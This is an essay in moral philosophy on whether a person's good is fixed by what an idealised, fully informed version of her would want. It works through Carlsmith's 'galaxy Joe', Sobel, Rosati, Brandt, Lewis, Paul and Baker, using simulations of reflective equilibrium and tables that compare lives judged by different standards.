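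It is hard to say what would justify Joe in giving up the puppies. Galaxy Joe could correctly answer every question in physics or medicine that Joe was able to check. This would be good evidence that he knows a great deal, but poor evidence that he still cares about what Joe cares about, because a sufficiently intelligent Clippy could answer the same questions.

Joe might treat galaxy Joe's opinion as testimony. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that even if a woman couldn't imagine pregnancy and parenthood, she could rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about their value. So Joe's inability to imagine the mirrors doesn't by itself make it irrational to trust galaxy Joe. But the woman can ask many mothers, including some who are like her and some who have regrets, and can understand most of what they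 tell her, whereas Joe has only galaxy Joe's testimony and can't understand what galaxy Joe is recommending.

For a subjectivist, galaxy Joe also can't tell Joe about any value that is independent of attitudes. He can only report that Joe would come to love the mirrors, just as someone on the refrigerator drug could report that Joe would come to love the hum.

Carlsmith uses other creatures to test the idea that galaxy Joe has authority because he grew out of Joe. One could start with a dog, or even an ant, and keep enlarging its mind until it was fully informed. Few people deciding whether to euthanise a dog would think they should defer to the galaxy-sized mind it could have become. A defender might reasonably answer that people, unlike dogs, want to know more and to reflect better. But this answer makes galaxy Joe's authority depend on Joe's attitude to the process that turns him into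 galaxy Joe.

### Choosing the procedure

A theorist could choose an idealisation procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, choose the one the person favours by her current standards, or choose the one she would favour by the standards it would give her. Carlsmith finds problems with each approach.

Full information is the most promising procedure a theorist could choose without consulting the agent. If there are no independent facts about value, a fully informed person has learned everything the world could teach her, but she may still not know what to do. If she couldn't decide between loyalty and honesty when she knew only some of the facts, knowing the rest may not help. She might also end up with different values depending on which books she read first. The theorist could also require her to be calm, empathetic and vividly imaginative, but would then have to defend each requirement.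 Carlsmith asks why we should consult "a cool hour, instead of a hot one". Without independent facts about value, the theorist can't answer that calm people are better at detecting what is valuable, so Enoch's challenge arises again.

Philosophers often describe careful reflection as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her particular judgements until they fit together. Carlsmith asks how she should weigh the simplicity of a principle against its fit with her intuitions. To simulate the process, Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, had to put numbers on these weights. The simulated agents tried to maximise the following score:

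score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well a theory fits the agent's current judgements. Systematicity is higher for theories that imply a lot from a few principles, and faithfulness is higher when the agent stays close to the judgements they began with. Each agent considered only seven sentences and their negations, connected by randomly generated arguments. Agents reached at least one full equilibrium in 13,621 runs. In 10,440 of these (77 per cent), the agent could reach only one. In the others, the agent could reach different conclusions from the same starting point, depending on how the program broke ties between equally good adjustments.

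Freivogel's agents could survey all the sentences at once. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulate agents who consider one case at a time, as people usually do. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, it can change the rule, apply the rule more or less strictly, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. Groups of ten agents often reached several different equilibria even when they all started with the same rule, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions. The groups did well at reaching agreement only when their members also considered the cases in the same order, handled conflicts alike, ranked the features of cases the same way, and had the same number of intuitions.

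We could think of these ten agents as ten ways one person's reflection might go. The simulation probably exaggerates how much they would differ, because its agents never reconsider a case once they have judged it. Still, both simulations suggest that the order of reflection, and even chance, can affect the views a person ends up with, and real people have far more than seven sentences to think about.

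The theorist could instead let the person choose the procedure by her present standards. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value. Carlsmith compares this to asking people who disagree about voting methods to settle the matter by voting in the best way. It is also unclear why her attitudes about reflection should overrule her other attitudes. Harriet's wish not to be cruel and her wish for her colleague to suffer are both desires, and a theorist who removes the second needs a reason for favouring the first.

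On this approach, the agent also cannot be wrong about the procedure. Suppose her favourite way of reflecting would lock in her present opinions before she had learned much. Most people would want to say she has made a mistake. She might think so herself if she discovered that the method would make her give up something she cherished, and she could reasonably blame the method.

Appealing to the procedure she would choose if she were more idealised doesn't settle which procedure to use, because it raises the same question about how to idealise her. One could require that P(s), the self that procedure P produces from s, approve of P, but too many procedures meet this condition. If someone brainwashed Joe into caring only about paperclips, the new Joe would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led him to care about paperclips.

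Mixing the two approaches doesn't help much. Carlsmith considers a rule on which Joe's values are what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for as long. He sees no reason to choose ten copies over a hundred, or a thousand years over a billion. In practice people stop reflecting when they run out of time, but the process he is looking for would *define* what is valuable relative to him, and any stopping point might leave in place a mistake that a longer process would remove.

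### Telling insight from corruption

Even if no procedure is privileged, we might still be able to rule out the bad ones. Carlsmith gives two examples that make this difficult. In one, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She now thinks of it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. The other example is a bliss machine that regularly leads people who spend time in it to regard such bliss as the highest good. The machine strongly rewards their brains, but the reward isn't different in kind from what they get from travel, good food or love.

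Carlsmith considers testing persuasion by asking whether it would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could convince people of anything is a suspicious source of values. The refrigerator drug would fail this test if it made people adore whichever sound they heard after taking it. But some ordinary attachments would fail too, since most people who love their home towns would have loved other towns if they had grown up there. And some corrupting messages may pass because their effect depends on their content. The egoist novel might have converted nobody if it had argued for generosity, and a drug that worked only on refrigerator hums would also pass.

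Another idea is to ask whether the person approves of the change afterwards. Harman (2009) examines this in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, using the example of a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she did, and her attitude will be reasonable. Harman thinks she should nevertheless wait until she is older.

There is a good case for treating a better-informed future self as an expert about what to believe, because beliefs always aim at the truth. The girl's future gladness is a weaker guide to what she should prefer, because reasonable preferences depend partly on whom one loves and what one has become. A mother can reasonably prefer that her child exists, but the girl doesn't yet have that child to love. Similarly, someone thinking of joining the army reserves may expect to become tougher and more respectful of authority,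 and to value those traits once she has them. Harman denies that this shows she should join.

In several of Harman's cases, the person would be glad whichever option she chose. If the girl waits, she will probably love a different child and be glad that she waited. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks the main mistake is to consider only the attitudes that would follow from one option. Howard gives the example of an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father might have predicted his son's gratitude correctly, but that didn't justify what he did. A son with unbroken legs would presumably have been glad that his father left them alone.

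Howard proposes comparing a person's later attitudes across all the relevant options. Harman discusses a related principle: if someone would reasonably be glad to have done something and would reasonably regret not doing it, then she should do it. This requires much more than approval afterwards. Taking the drug doesn't meet the requirement, because people who never take it don't regret that refrigerators bore them. Harman doesn't endorse the principle, and says that her cases give reason to worry about it too. One worry is that some changes affect a person's capacity for regret. A discontented woman might regret almost any life she chose, but not a life in the bliss machine. The comparison would then favour the machine even if it did nothing for the things she now cares about.

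Howard also suggests a way to see that some approval is unreliable without deciding which life is better. Following Jon Elster, Howard calls a preference adaptive if someone forms it unconsciously in response to having fewer options. The clown's father can love clowning and still admit that a boy with broken legs has fewer careers open to him. His son's later approval may then be indistinguishable from making the best of things. Lost options are a useful warning sign, including in cults that cut members off from their jobs and friends. But parenthood and serious musical training also close off options, and we can't judge whether they close off too many without knowing which options are worth keeping.

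### Stricter tests

A stricter test would require approval both before and after the change. The altruist would reject the egoist novel if she had an accurate description of what it would do to her. Most people would reject the refrigerator drug, and nobody could justify brainwashing by pointing to its victims' gratitude. But this test also lets an agent's present standards rule out any change. The bigot who would lose his hatred after two weeks on an island would refuse to go if he knew this would happen. Galaxy Joe fails the test too, because Joe can't understand a description of Galaxy Joe well enough to approve.

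Small steps might make the veto less restrictive. Joe could become slightly better informed, check that he still trusted the result, and let this new self decide on the next step. Each self could understand the next, which is an improvement on jumping straight to galaxy Joe.

Even if each self approves of the next in this way, the first may not approve of the last. Suppose Joe trusts any successor who would agree with him about at least 95 of 100 important choices, and all his successors have the same policy. Each step could change five choices, so after twenty steps the latest self could disagree with the original Joe about all hundred, even though each self trusted the next. The student who gradually joined a religious group went through something similar.

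If we also require that Joe can always go back, someone else must have the power to reverse the change, because a self who likes what he has become won't want to. Carlsmith imagines copies of himself watching over another copy who explores some risky idea. In ordinary life, a person might ask an old friend to tell her if she seems to be changing for the worse. This is a sensible precaution, and it works best when the friend hasn't gone through the same change. But it protects the person she was at the start, and the friend may well mistake an improvement for a loss.

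Agreement among many procedures seems like a more impartial test. If Joe would come to value something whether he read philosophy or novels first, and whether he reflected alone or in company, then no single book or mood explains why he values it. A love of refrigerators that appears only after taking one drug looks like a product of the drug. But the procedures could also agree because they share an influence. Carlsmith worries that some idea might take over every version of him on the way to full information, and he might still want to call that result a corruption. The test also depends on which procedures are included. Counting brainwashing would leave little agreement about anything, but to exclude it, someone must already have decided that it is not a way of idealising people.

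These tests are still worth using together. If someone learns that a group's methods would work for any doctrine, that its members have few ways to leave, and that her present self would be appalled by the result, she has good reason to stay away. But she has this reason because she cares about her independence and what she would lose. A person who wanted above all to surrender her will to a leader might see the same facts as reasons to join.

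### The authority an agent gives

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are candidate advisors, with as much authority as a person decides to give them. He accepts that someone who already values a thing can be mistaken about how to get it. Beyond that, he thinks, a person partly has to create her values by choosing. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that "your counterfactual self does not bind you", so the friend would be free to reject that self.

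Carlsmith supports this with a puzzle about someone who has already become ideal. Suppose she believes that whatever she would judge good with full information is good. Once she has full information, she asks whether pleasure is good. On her theory, pleasure is good if she would judge it good, and she is now the person who has to make that judgement. So at some point she has to stop predicting her verdict and reach one. Carlsmith admits that this puzzle doesn't affect every version of the view. If the theory relies on her desires instead of her judgements, for instance, she may simply find that she has those desires.

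Carlsmith still consults imaginary advisors. One he likes is a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see how Carlsmith's actions affect other people, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost making copies of itself, altering their minds and building a civilisation. He still wishes them well, but as they become harder to understand, he grows less confident that their values are good relative to him. Eventually, he thinks, saying whether they have gone wrong would be more like making a decision than discovering a fact.

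### Whether partial agreement is enough

The best reply to Carlsmith is that a standard can be useful without being precise. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald. Carlsmith takes this reply seriously, and expects that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. He also allows that he might be right to defer to nearly all of these selves, despite their disagreements, if the alternative were to act on his present ignorance.

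Freivogel's simulations give this reply some support. The program paired agents who had different starting points but faced the same arguments. Only 7 per cent of the pairs compared had compatible judgements at the start, but 31 per cent did at the end. When Freivogel ran the process from every possible starting point, a typical set of arguments led about 870 of them to a full equilibrium, and these ended in only 22 different sets of judgements. Reflection therefore eliminated many positions, but for every sentence, some agents ended up accepting it and others ended up accepting its negation. Agreement also increased when systematicity had more weight, so it depends partly on how much a theorist values simple principles, and the simulations can't settle how much they should matter.

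Partial agreement among her possible selves might give the woman who is indifferent to quartets some guidance. Those selves include a violinist, a golfer and a scholar of Sanskrit, who will recommend different ways of spending the next ten years. They may all want her to look after her health and avoid debt, but she probably wants that already. They might also all wish she had made peace with her brother, whom she hardly thinks about now. This would be new to her, and hard to dismiss as the bias of someone who happened to take up the violin. So partial agreement can sometimes correct a person's present views. She seems much less likely to learn from it whether to love quartets, since her possible selves differ on that sort of thing.

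Waiting for the procedures to converge is a reasonable policy for an agent who has no firm views. The argument for it is that she will learn something important if they converge, and that if they don't, every outcome is equally good and she has lost nothing. But a committed altruist has a great deal to lose, because she may give up what she cares about most for values she reached by accident.

Carlsmith goes further and says that a person could reject her idealised selves even if they all agreed. This is harder to accept. If every way of reflecting that she respected made her regret the quarrel with her brother, it would be strange for her just to say that she had chosen otherwise. She could reasonably reject the advice if she suspected that the same harmful idea had influenced every version of her, or if following it would destroy something she loves. But then she would have a reason to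 reject it, and wouldn't just be exercising a power to choose.

### Choosing by present standards

The same point applies to choosing whom to trust. Carlsmith trusts his ghost because it sees other people's lives vividly and because he knows what it is. He already values both in an advisor. If every such choice rests on the person's present standards, his view is close to Williams's internalism, which already allows someone to deliberate about which of her conflicting concerns matters more. If a choice rests on nothing, it is hard to see why it should have more authority than a coin toss. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary, but he expects such choices to differ from picking one of two identical things, because the person isn't indifferent.

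There may be a third possibility between these two. A person's present standards can rule out many advisors without ranking the ones that remain. Suppose the listener respects both people who devote themselves to difficult new interests and people who are content with what they have, and nothing she cares about favours becoming one rather than the other. She decides to trust the version of herself who took up music. Her standards permitted this decision but didn't require it, so Williams couldn't call it the only conclusion sound deliberation allowed. Once she has made it, she cares about becoming that person and has an ordinary reason to practise.

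On this account, her trained self's preference didn't give her a reason before she decided to trust it. It is also unclear how firmly that decision binds her afterwards. In November, when the scales are tedious and the trained self would want her to carry on, she could decide to trust the contented version of herself instead, which her earlier standards also permitted. If she can change advisors whenever the advice is unwelcome, she can hardly go wrong by ignoring it. A subjectivist could say that she has now grown attached to the project and would be letting herself down by quitting. That may be true by November, but she had hardly had time to become attached to the project on the day she signed up.

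## How an idealised preference is worked out by simulation, and where this fails

The violinist the listener might become doesn't exist, so the listener, or somebody acting for her, has to work out what the violinist would want her to do in November. This usually means simulating the violinist, in imagination or in a thought experiment, and seeing what results.

### Running a decision process off-line

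People can do something similar when they predict one another. If the listener wonders whether her brother would book a cheap flight that leaves at five in the morning, she could reason from a general belief, such as that people who sleep badly avoid early flights. Or she could pretend to have his bank balance and his dislike of mornings, and see what she feels inclined to do. *Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, explains that such pretence, unlike theorising, needs no general beliefs about what causes people to act. Instead, she uses make-believe states and runs her own decision-making system "off-line", so that she predicts what her brother would do without booking a flight herself.

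Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman both developed this idea in the 1980s, but they disagreed about how she reaches the prediction. Goldman thought that she notices what she has decided in pretence and then attributes the same decision to her brother. Gordon thought that she needs no inference from herself to him, because in imagination she has taken his point of view and is already deciding as him.

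Goldman's *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995) applied the idea of simulation to comparing how well off different people are. Mauro Rossi's *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014) separates Goldman's claim that ordinary people make such comparisons by simulation from his claim that simulation is a reliable way to make them. Rossi re-examines the claim about reliability, which also matters most for the listener, because a future self with different standards is in many ways like another person.

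Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is really a form of theorising. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer will depend on how much physics he knows. Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, work in much the same way as the person simulating them. Given the right pretend beliefs and desires, her mind will do what theirs would, so she needs no theory of how it works.

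That is a good reply about early flights, but a weaker one about the trained listener. The untrained listener can use her own decision-making system to simulate her trained self's choices, but she can't use her own ear to simulate hearing the inner voices of a fugue, because she can't follow them. For that part of the simulation she is in much the same position as Dennett with his bridge, and has to rely on what she has heard about trained listening.

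### Which standards to run

A simulation needs standards as well as circumstances. The listener prefers an evening at home to one of quartets by her present standards *s*, but she would prefer the quartets by the standards *t* she would have after training. Suppose she pretends that ten years have passed, she has had her lessons, and she has a ticket for tonight.

If the listener keeps her own standards in the simulation, she will choose to stay at home. But she has only imagined herself, bored, in a musician's seat, and has learned nothing about how the musician's evening would go. If she pretends to have *t* as well, she will choose the quartets. This is the right answer about the musician, but it is the answer of someone who already loves quartets, and the listener wanted to know what she has reason to do now.

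Alex Voorhoeve finds a similar dilemma in preference-based measures of welfare. If we evaluate a change in someone's preferences by those she will have afterwards, we neglect her present interest in shaping what she comes to want. If we use her present preferences instead, we judge her later life by values that may by then be very alien to her.

Simulating the acquired standards without adopting them does not avoid the dilemma. The listener could simulate the musician, find that she would be absorbed for three hours every Thursday, and evaluate that fact by *s*, as she would any other accurate forecast. But even from a perfect simulation she could learn only what *t* recommends, and she would still have to decide whether *t* should count.

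Philosophers have mostly asked whether anyone could carry out such a simulation. In a LessWrong article about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 distinguish a theory that defines a person's good by what her informed self would want from a method for finding out what is good for her. The theory has to give a definite and plausible answer in every case, but the method can be useful despite some gaps and mistakes. An objection that refutes the theory may therefore leave the method usable.

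### Learning about lives without living them

In 1979, Richard Brandt described one of the most concrete procedures. A person repeatedly pictures the facts relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", though it requires no therapist and relies only on facts and logic. He counted a desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment. Suppose the listener avoids concerts because a teacher once humiliated her in a music lesson. If she reminds herself often enough that nobody in the audience will test her, the aversion may disappear.

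Brandt saw that his test might count too many desires as irrational. People often like carols because they associate them with childhood Christmases, and repeatedly reminding themselves that the carols are not the presents might weaken the liking. Affection for one's mother might weaken similarly. He therefore counted a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this is no restriction, because what *would* happen to a desire still depends on what we can conceive. This seems too harsh, since what would happen can differ from what we can conceive. A wine glass would break if dropped and a steel cup would not, even if neither is ever dropped and we can conceive of either breaking.

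A more worrying problem is that a desire might fade for reasons unrelated to its merits. A music lover who kept vividly picturing violin strings being made from sheep's intestines might lose her desire to hear string quartets. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, mentions Donald Hubin's concern that the effect of information on basic desires may be purely causal, and so not obviously a rational improvement. Brandt could say that the intestines are irrelevant, but he would then need a way to tell which facts are relevant before he knew what she had reason to want.

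Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that the same facts can affect people's desires differently depending on how those facts are represented. The listener might be willing to practise "an hour a day" for ten years but horrified by "3,650 hours", though the amount is the same. Asking for the most vivid representation doesn't help her choose between picturing herself playing scales on a wet Tuesday and picturing her first concert, if both pictures are equally vivid.

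A defender could show her every representation and see where her desires settle, but that may depend on the order in which she sees them. Someone who just wants advice therefore has reason to try several descriptions and distrust any preference that changes with the wording. The problem is much more serious for Brandt's definition, because several incompatible preferences would qualify equally well as the informed one.

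David Lewis relied on imagination instead of repeated exposure. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), he holds that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. As Sobel points out, this requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every true proposition. The listener needn't know what the strings are made of unless it affects what the music is like for her.

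This partly answers Velleman, because one way of representing an evening is better than another if it comes closer to what living through the evening would be like. On Lewis's theory, the listener should ask whether she would want to love quartets if she could fully imagine loving them, rather than whether she wants to hear them or whether her trained self would. She answers using the dispositions she has now, and *t* comes in only as part of what she imagines, so the theory gives priority to her present standards. Lewis admitted that, by tying value to people's dispositions, his theory came "too close for comfort" to implying that other things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though he thought it did not quite imply this.

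Lewis's procedure works only if people can imagine the options, and L. A. Paul thinks they often can't. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that someone who decides whether to have a child by projecting what it would be like for her does not choose rationally, whichever way she decides. In a later book, Paul describes two kinds of transformative experience, which Friedman (2015) explains in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned without it, and *personally* transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Learning to love quartets may well be transformative in both ways.

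Paul holds that people normally make such decisions by mentally simulating each outcome, but lack the information to do this for a new kind of experience. They could rely on statistics or other people's testimony instead, but she thinks this would alienate them from their own choices. *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting* (2013), a post about the argument on Kieran Healy's website, also questions how useful this testimony is. Until a woman has had a child, she can't know whether she resembles the people who love being parents or those who are happier without children. A mother who says she is happier now may say so only because she can't truly imagine life without her child.

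Friedman replies that before a new experience, people don't know exactly how it will feel, but they usually know roughly how it will feel and a great deal else about it. Someone who has never met a shark can rationally prefer not to be mauled by one. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that she is the rare person who would find it ecstatic, and Friedman asks why we should take similar possibilities more seriously when the choice is about having children. Friedman also doubts that a woman who has always badly wanted a child is alienated from her decision if she acts on this wish without first imagining parenthood in detail.

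The shark case is easier than the music case because the mauling would rank last on almost any way of filling in the missing details, while the listener's choice depends on whether she would be bored or enthralled. But she can have good evidence that she would be enthralled without knowing what that is like, so Paul's argument mainly shows a limit on how people can make such decisions. It doesn't refute a definition of a person's good in terms of what she would want if she *could* imagine everything. When an experience is also personally transformative, accurate imagination isn't enough, because she still has to decide which set of preferences to use.

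### Living every life

If the informed self can't learn enough from imagination or reports, perhaps she has to live the lives she compares. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that requiring this leads to so many difficulties that the whole approach is "unworkable". He starts from the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only after experiencing them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

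The simplest procedure would have the informed self live the lives one after another. Sobel gives an example of how this fails: someone who has already experienced several possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, after ten years as a violinist, the listener couldn't experience her quiet evenings as she did before, because she would now notice that the neighbour's piano was out of tune.

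Sobel therefore considers a version with amnesia. The informed self lives one life, forgets it before living the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a life, from a perspective shaped by all the others, may be very different from living it. An evening at home might seem unbearably dull or wonderfully peaceful to someone who also remembers war and sainthood, but neither reaction would show what the evening was like for the woman who spent it reading on the sofa.

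A defender could reply that the memories might include how each evening seemed at the time. But the informed self still has to rank the evenings. If she judges each one by the standards she had at the time, she has separate verdicts but no comparison between them. If she instead uses the standards she has once all her memories return, she is using a mixture that the listener has never held. This makes Sobel's objection strong, and a better memory wouldn't remove it.

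He also worries that the process might drive her insane. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that anyone who could survive such a process might be too unlike the actual person to set the standard for her good. The worry about insanity seems less damaging than the problem about recollection. We can usually recognise a breakdown as a side effect of the test rather than a discovery about quartets, so the theorist could disregard advice that depends on it. In milder cases, where someone comes back shaken, it is hard to say whether she has been damaged or has learned something.

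Even a sane informed self might advise the actual person to die. Having known far better lives, she might think of the actual person's life as most people think of life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Sobel worries that the informed self would be reacting to the contrast with her own life, even if the actual person's life was perfectly pleasant. He doesn't deny that death is sometimes good for someone.

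One could ask the informed self to rank only the lives that the actual person can lead. She would then no longer rank a genius's life above the lives open to that person, but death is also one of the person's options, and the contrast with her own condition might still affect where she ranks it. If informed preferences *define* what is good for the person, this effect cannot be a bias, because there is no independent standard for the ranking to depart from. Someone who uses the simulation only as evidence of what is good for the person can suspect bias and seek another opinion, as a patient might with a pessimistic doctor.

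### An advisor who suits every life

Connie Rosati's 1995 argument concerns the advisor's character, not her memory. Norlin explains it by contrasting two kinds of choice. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change anyone's tastes. But someone deciding whether to live as a sympathetic person or a stubbornly insensitive one is also choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. Normal people can fully appreciate one of these lives only if they are already the right sort of person for it. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

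Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Shemmer thinks Rosati's argument works against the view that the advisor must be fully informed, because she would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. But perhaps she could occupy them in turn. A good novelist can write convincingly from the point of view of a kind character and then an obtuse one, and still have a view about which of them lives better.

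But the novelist's view comes from her own standards, which may differ from both characters'. If the advisor is like the novelist, she judges the listener's possible lives by standards that come from outside those lives. If she has no standards except those of the life she is currently imagining, she will like each life while she imagines it and have no overall preference. So even if Rosati's advisor is possible, she faces the listener's original dilemma.

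Sobel later became more hopeful. According to Bramble's review of *From Valuing to Value*, a 2016 collection of Sobel's essays, Sobel now doubts whether a subjectivist needs to fit so much experience into one mind. The informed self might compare possible futures two at a time, without comparing every future with every other. Bramble remains unconvinced that anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking of possible lives this way. Comparing two at a time reduces what the informed self has to remember, but it doesn't help with the listener's choice, which involves only two lives and is hard because each comes with its own standards.

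Sobel's other suggestion avoids comparing lives. A theorist could measure how far a person's preferences are satisfied within a single life and give a score such as 74 percent. Sobel calls such theories "isolatable". Bramble objects that a person's preferences about how her actual life is going can't be well informed unless she knows a lot about other lives she might have led.

The percentages also give strange results. If the violinist wants a great deal and gets 74 percent of it, while the woman who stays at home has modest wishes and gets 80 percent, the theory implies that the woman at home is better off, mainly because she wants less. Someone who takes the refrigerator drug, cares about nothing but the hum and hears it all day would score 100. An isolatable theory avoids Rosati's argument by measuring each life only against its own standards, so it gives no grounds for objecting when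 a person's standards change to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### An advisor who knows everything

Baker's own argument is that a perfectly rational, omniscient agent couldn't deliberate at all. Suppose such an agent is going to order tea tomorrow. She is already certain of this, not only because she has decided on it but also because she can infer it from the laws of nature and the present state of her brain. Nothing she chooses can change this belief, and she can't rationally decide on coffee while certain that she will order tea. The fact that she will order tea implies that ordering anything else is out of her power.

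Ordinary predictions don't have this effect. Someone who expects to miss a deadline may still sensibly think about how to meet it, because she might prove her prediction wrong, whereas Baker's agent knows that she won't do so. This is a problem for theories like Smith's, which explain all reasons for action by what an ideal deliberator would choose or advise.

Perhaps the deliberator could set aside what she knows about her future while she deliberates, as a teacher marking an essay sets aside what she knows about the student's taste in music. Baker replies that this makes sense only when the information is irrelevant or likely to mislead. If the right answer is defined as whatever fully informed deliberation would produce, the theorist can't decide beforehand that some of the information would mislead the deliberator.

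Making her an advisor doesn't solve the problem either. A good advisor has to know what the person she advises would do in all sorts of circumstances, including after becoming ideally rational and informed. But that person, once idealised, *is* the advisor, so the advisor would again know her own choices in advance. Baker imagines that the only way to stop an army of demons is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. An advisor couldn't say whether to drink it without knowing whether the ideal drinker would fight the demons or join them.

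The obvious compromise is an advisor who knows everything except her own choices. Baker answers that an advisor could be almost perfect in at least two other ways: she could know everything but be unable to control her desires by deliberating, or she could deliberate incoherently despite what she knows. Choosing one of the three would be arbitrary unless we could show that its failing was the least serious. This seems a fair challenge to a theory that claims to explain every reason anyone has. But an advisor who doesn't know her own choices seems good enough for a decision about music lessons.

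Baker doesn't extend the argument to theories like Railton's, which cover only a person's own good, and grants that Brandt's kind of theory may escape it. Brandt's informed self doesn't have to deliberate, because all that matters is which of her desires survive exposure to the facts. But that brings back the problem of the sheep's intestines. Baker's problem hardly arises for someone who only wants to find out what would be good for the listener, since the simulation doesn't need to include the advisor's own future.

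### Voting among informed selves

A single advisor may also change her mind. The listener's informed self might recommend music at forty, Sanskrit at fifty-five and evenings at home at seventy. Sobel raised this in 1994 as the problem of "too many voices". Picking one age would be arbitrary, and a theorist who expects the informed self to give the same advice at every age needs to argue for that.

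Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose a model, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, that simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and make trades with one another. No member has to live more than one life, so the model avoids both of Sobel's objections about amnesia. They concede that it may not avoid his objection about advice to die.

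Voting doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose the parliament has three members:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener at forty | music | Sanskrit | home |
| Listener at fifty-five | Sanskrit | home | music |
| Listener at seventy | home | music | Sanskrit |

Music beats Sanskrit, Sanskrit beats home, and home beats music, each by two votes to one. Whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

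The result also depends on who is in the parliament. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, choosing members at random could leave the vote to the mad. Somebody has to decide whom to exclude, and needs standards for doing so. No member has lived all the lives under discussion, so each may misjudge the others' lives. These are serious faults if the vote is meant to define what is good for the listener, because that shouldn't depend on whether five or six violinists happened to be chosen. They matter less if the vote is only evidence of what is good for the listener. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted, and many people would probably agree.

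For a subjectivist, the vote could be evidence about what the listener cares about now, but not of the value of music itself. If it is such evidence, she should weigh it by *s*.

Trading could break the deadlock between the three members. The forty-year-old might give up some evenings of practice if the seventy-year-old stopped opposing the lessons. But a fair trade would have to reflect how much the music matters to one and how much the quiet matters to the other. Simulating each of them would show what she prefers, and perhaps how strongly compared with her other preferences, but it wouldn't put the two strengths on a common scale.

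## How to choose between lives that would be judged by different standards

Even a perfect simulation would leave the listener with ratings on two different scales. Suppose she now rates whole lives and not single evenings, and knows how she would rate both lives by each set of standards:

| Standards | Stay | Train |
|---|---|---|
| *s* (present) | 8 | 5 |
| *t* (acquired by training) | 3 | 9 |

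By her present standards she should stay, because she gives the quiet life an 8 and the musical life a 5. If she judges each life by the standards she would hold while living it, she should train, because she would give the musical life a 9 and the quiet life an 8.

But the 9 and the 8 come from different scales. Each scale records the order of a person's preferences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Halving both *t* ratings, to 1.5 and 4.5, leaves the trained listener's preferences unchanged but reverses the advice, because 4.5 is less than 8.

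She could also take an average, giving *t* a weight of w and *s* a weight of 1 − w:

value of Stay = 8(1 − w) + 3w = 8 − 5w

value of Train = 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

Training scores higher if w, the weight she gives her trained self, is more than 1/3. After the *t* ratings are halved, it scores higher only if w is more than 1/2. So if w is 0.4, what she should do depends on the choice of units.

An average does require less of the scales than a direct comparison of 9 with 8, because it needs only units of the same size, while the direct comparison also needs a shared zero. If we subtracted 2 from both *t* ratings, the direct comparison would favour staying, by 8 to 7, but training would still have the higher average at any weight above 1/3.

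### When there may be no answer

In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Baumann (2018) argues that for many big decisions no common scale exists. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. She has no preference yet, but she knows she will strongly prefer whichever life she ends up with. Baumann thinks she is choosing on behalf of her future self, but her two possible future selves disagree, and she has no further standard for choosing between them.

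One way to construct a common scale is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst option a 0 and her best option a 1. If the listener's only options are staying and training, staying gets a 1 by *s* and training gets a 1 by *t*, so the two lives tie. Now suppose her trained self hears about a job in a famous quartet, which she would rate at 15 on the original *t* scale but has no chance of getting. Her ratings now run from 3 to 15, so the 9 she gives her own life becomes (9 − 3)/(15 − 3), or 0.5. The rule now implies that she would have been much better off at home, although the only change is that she has heard of a better job.

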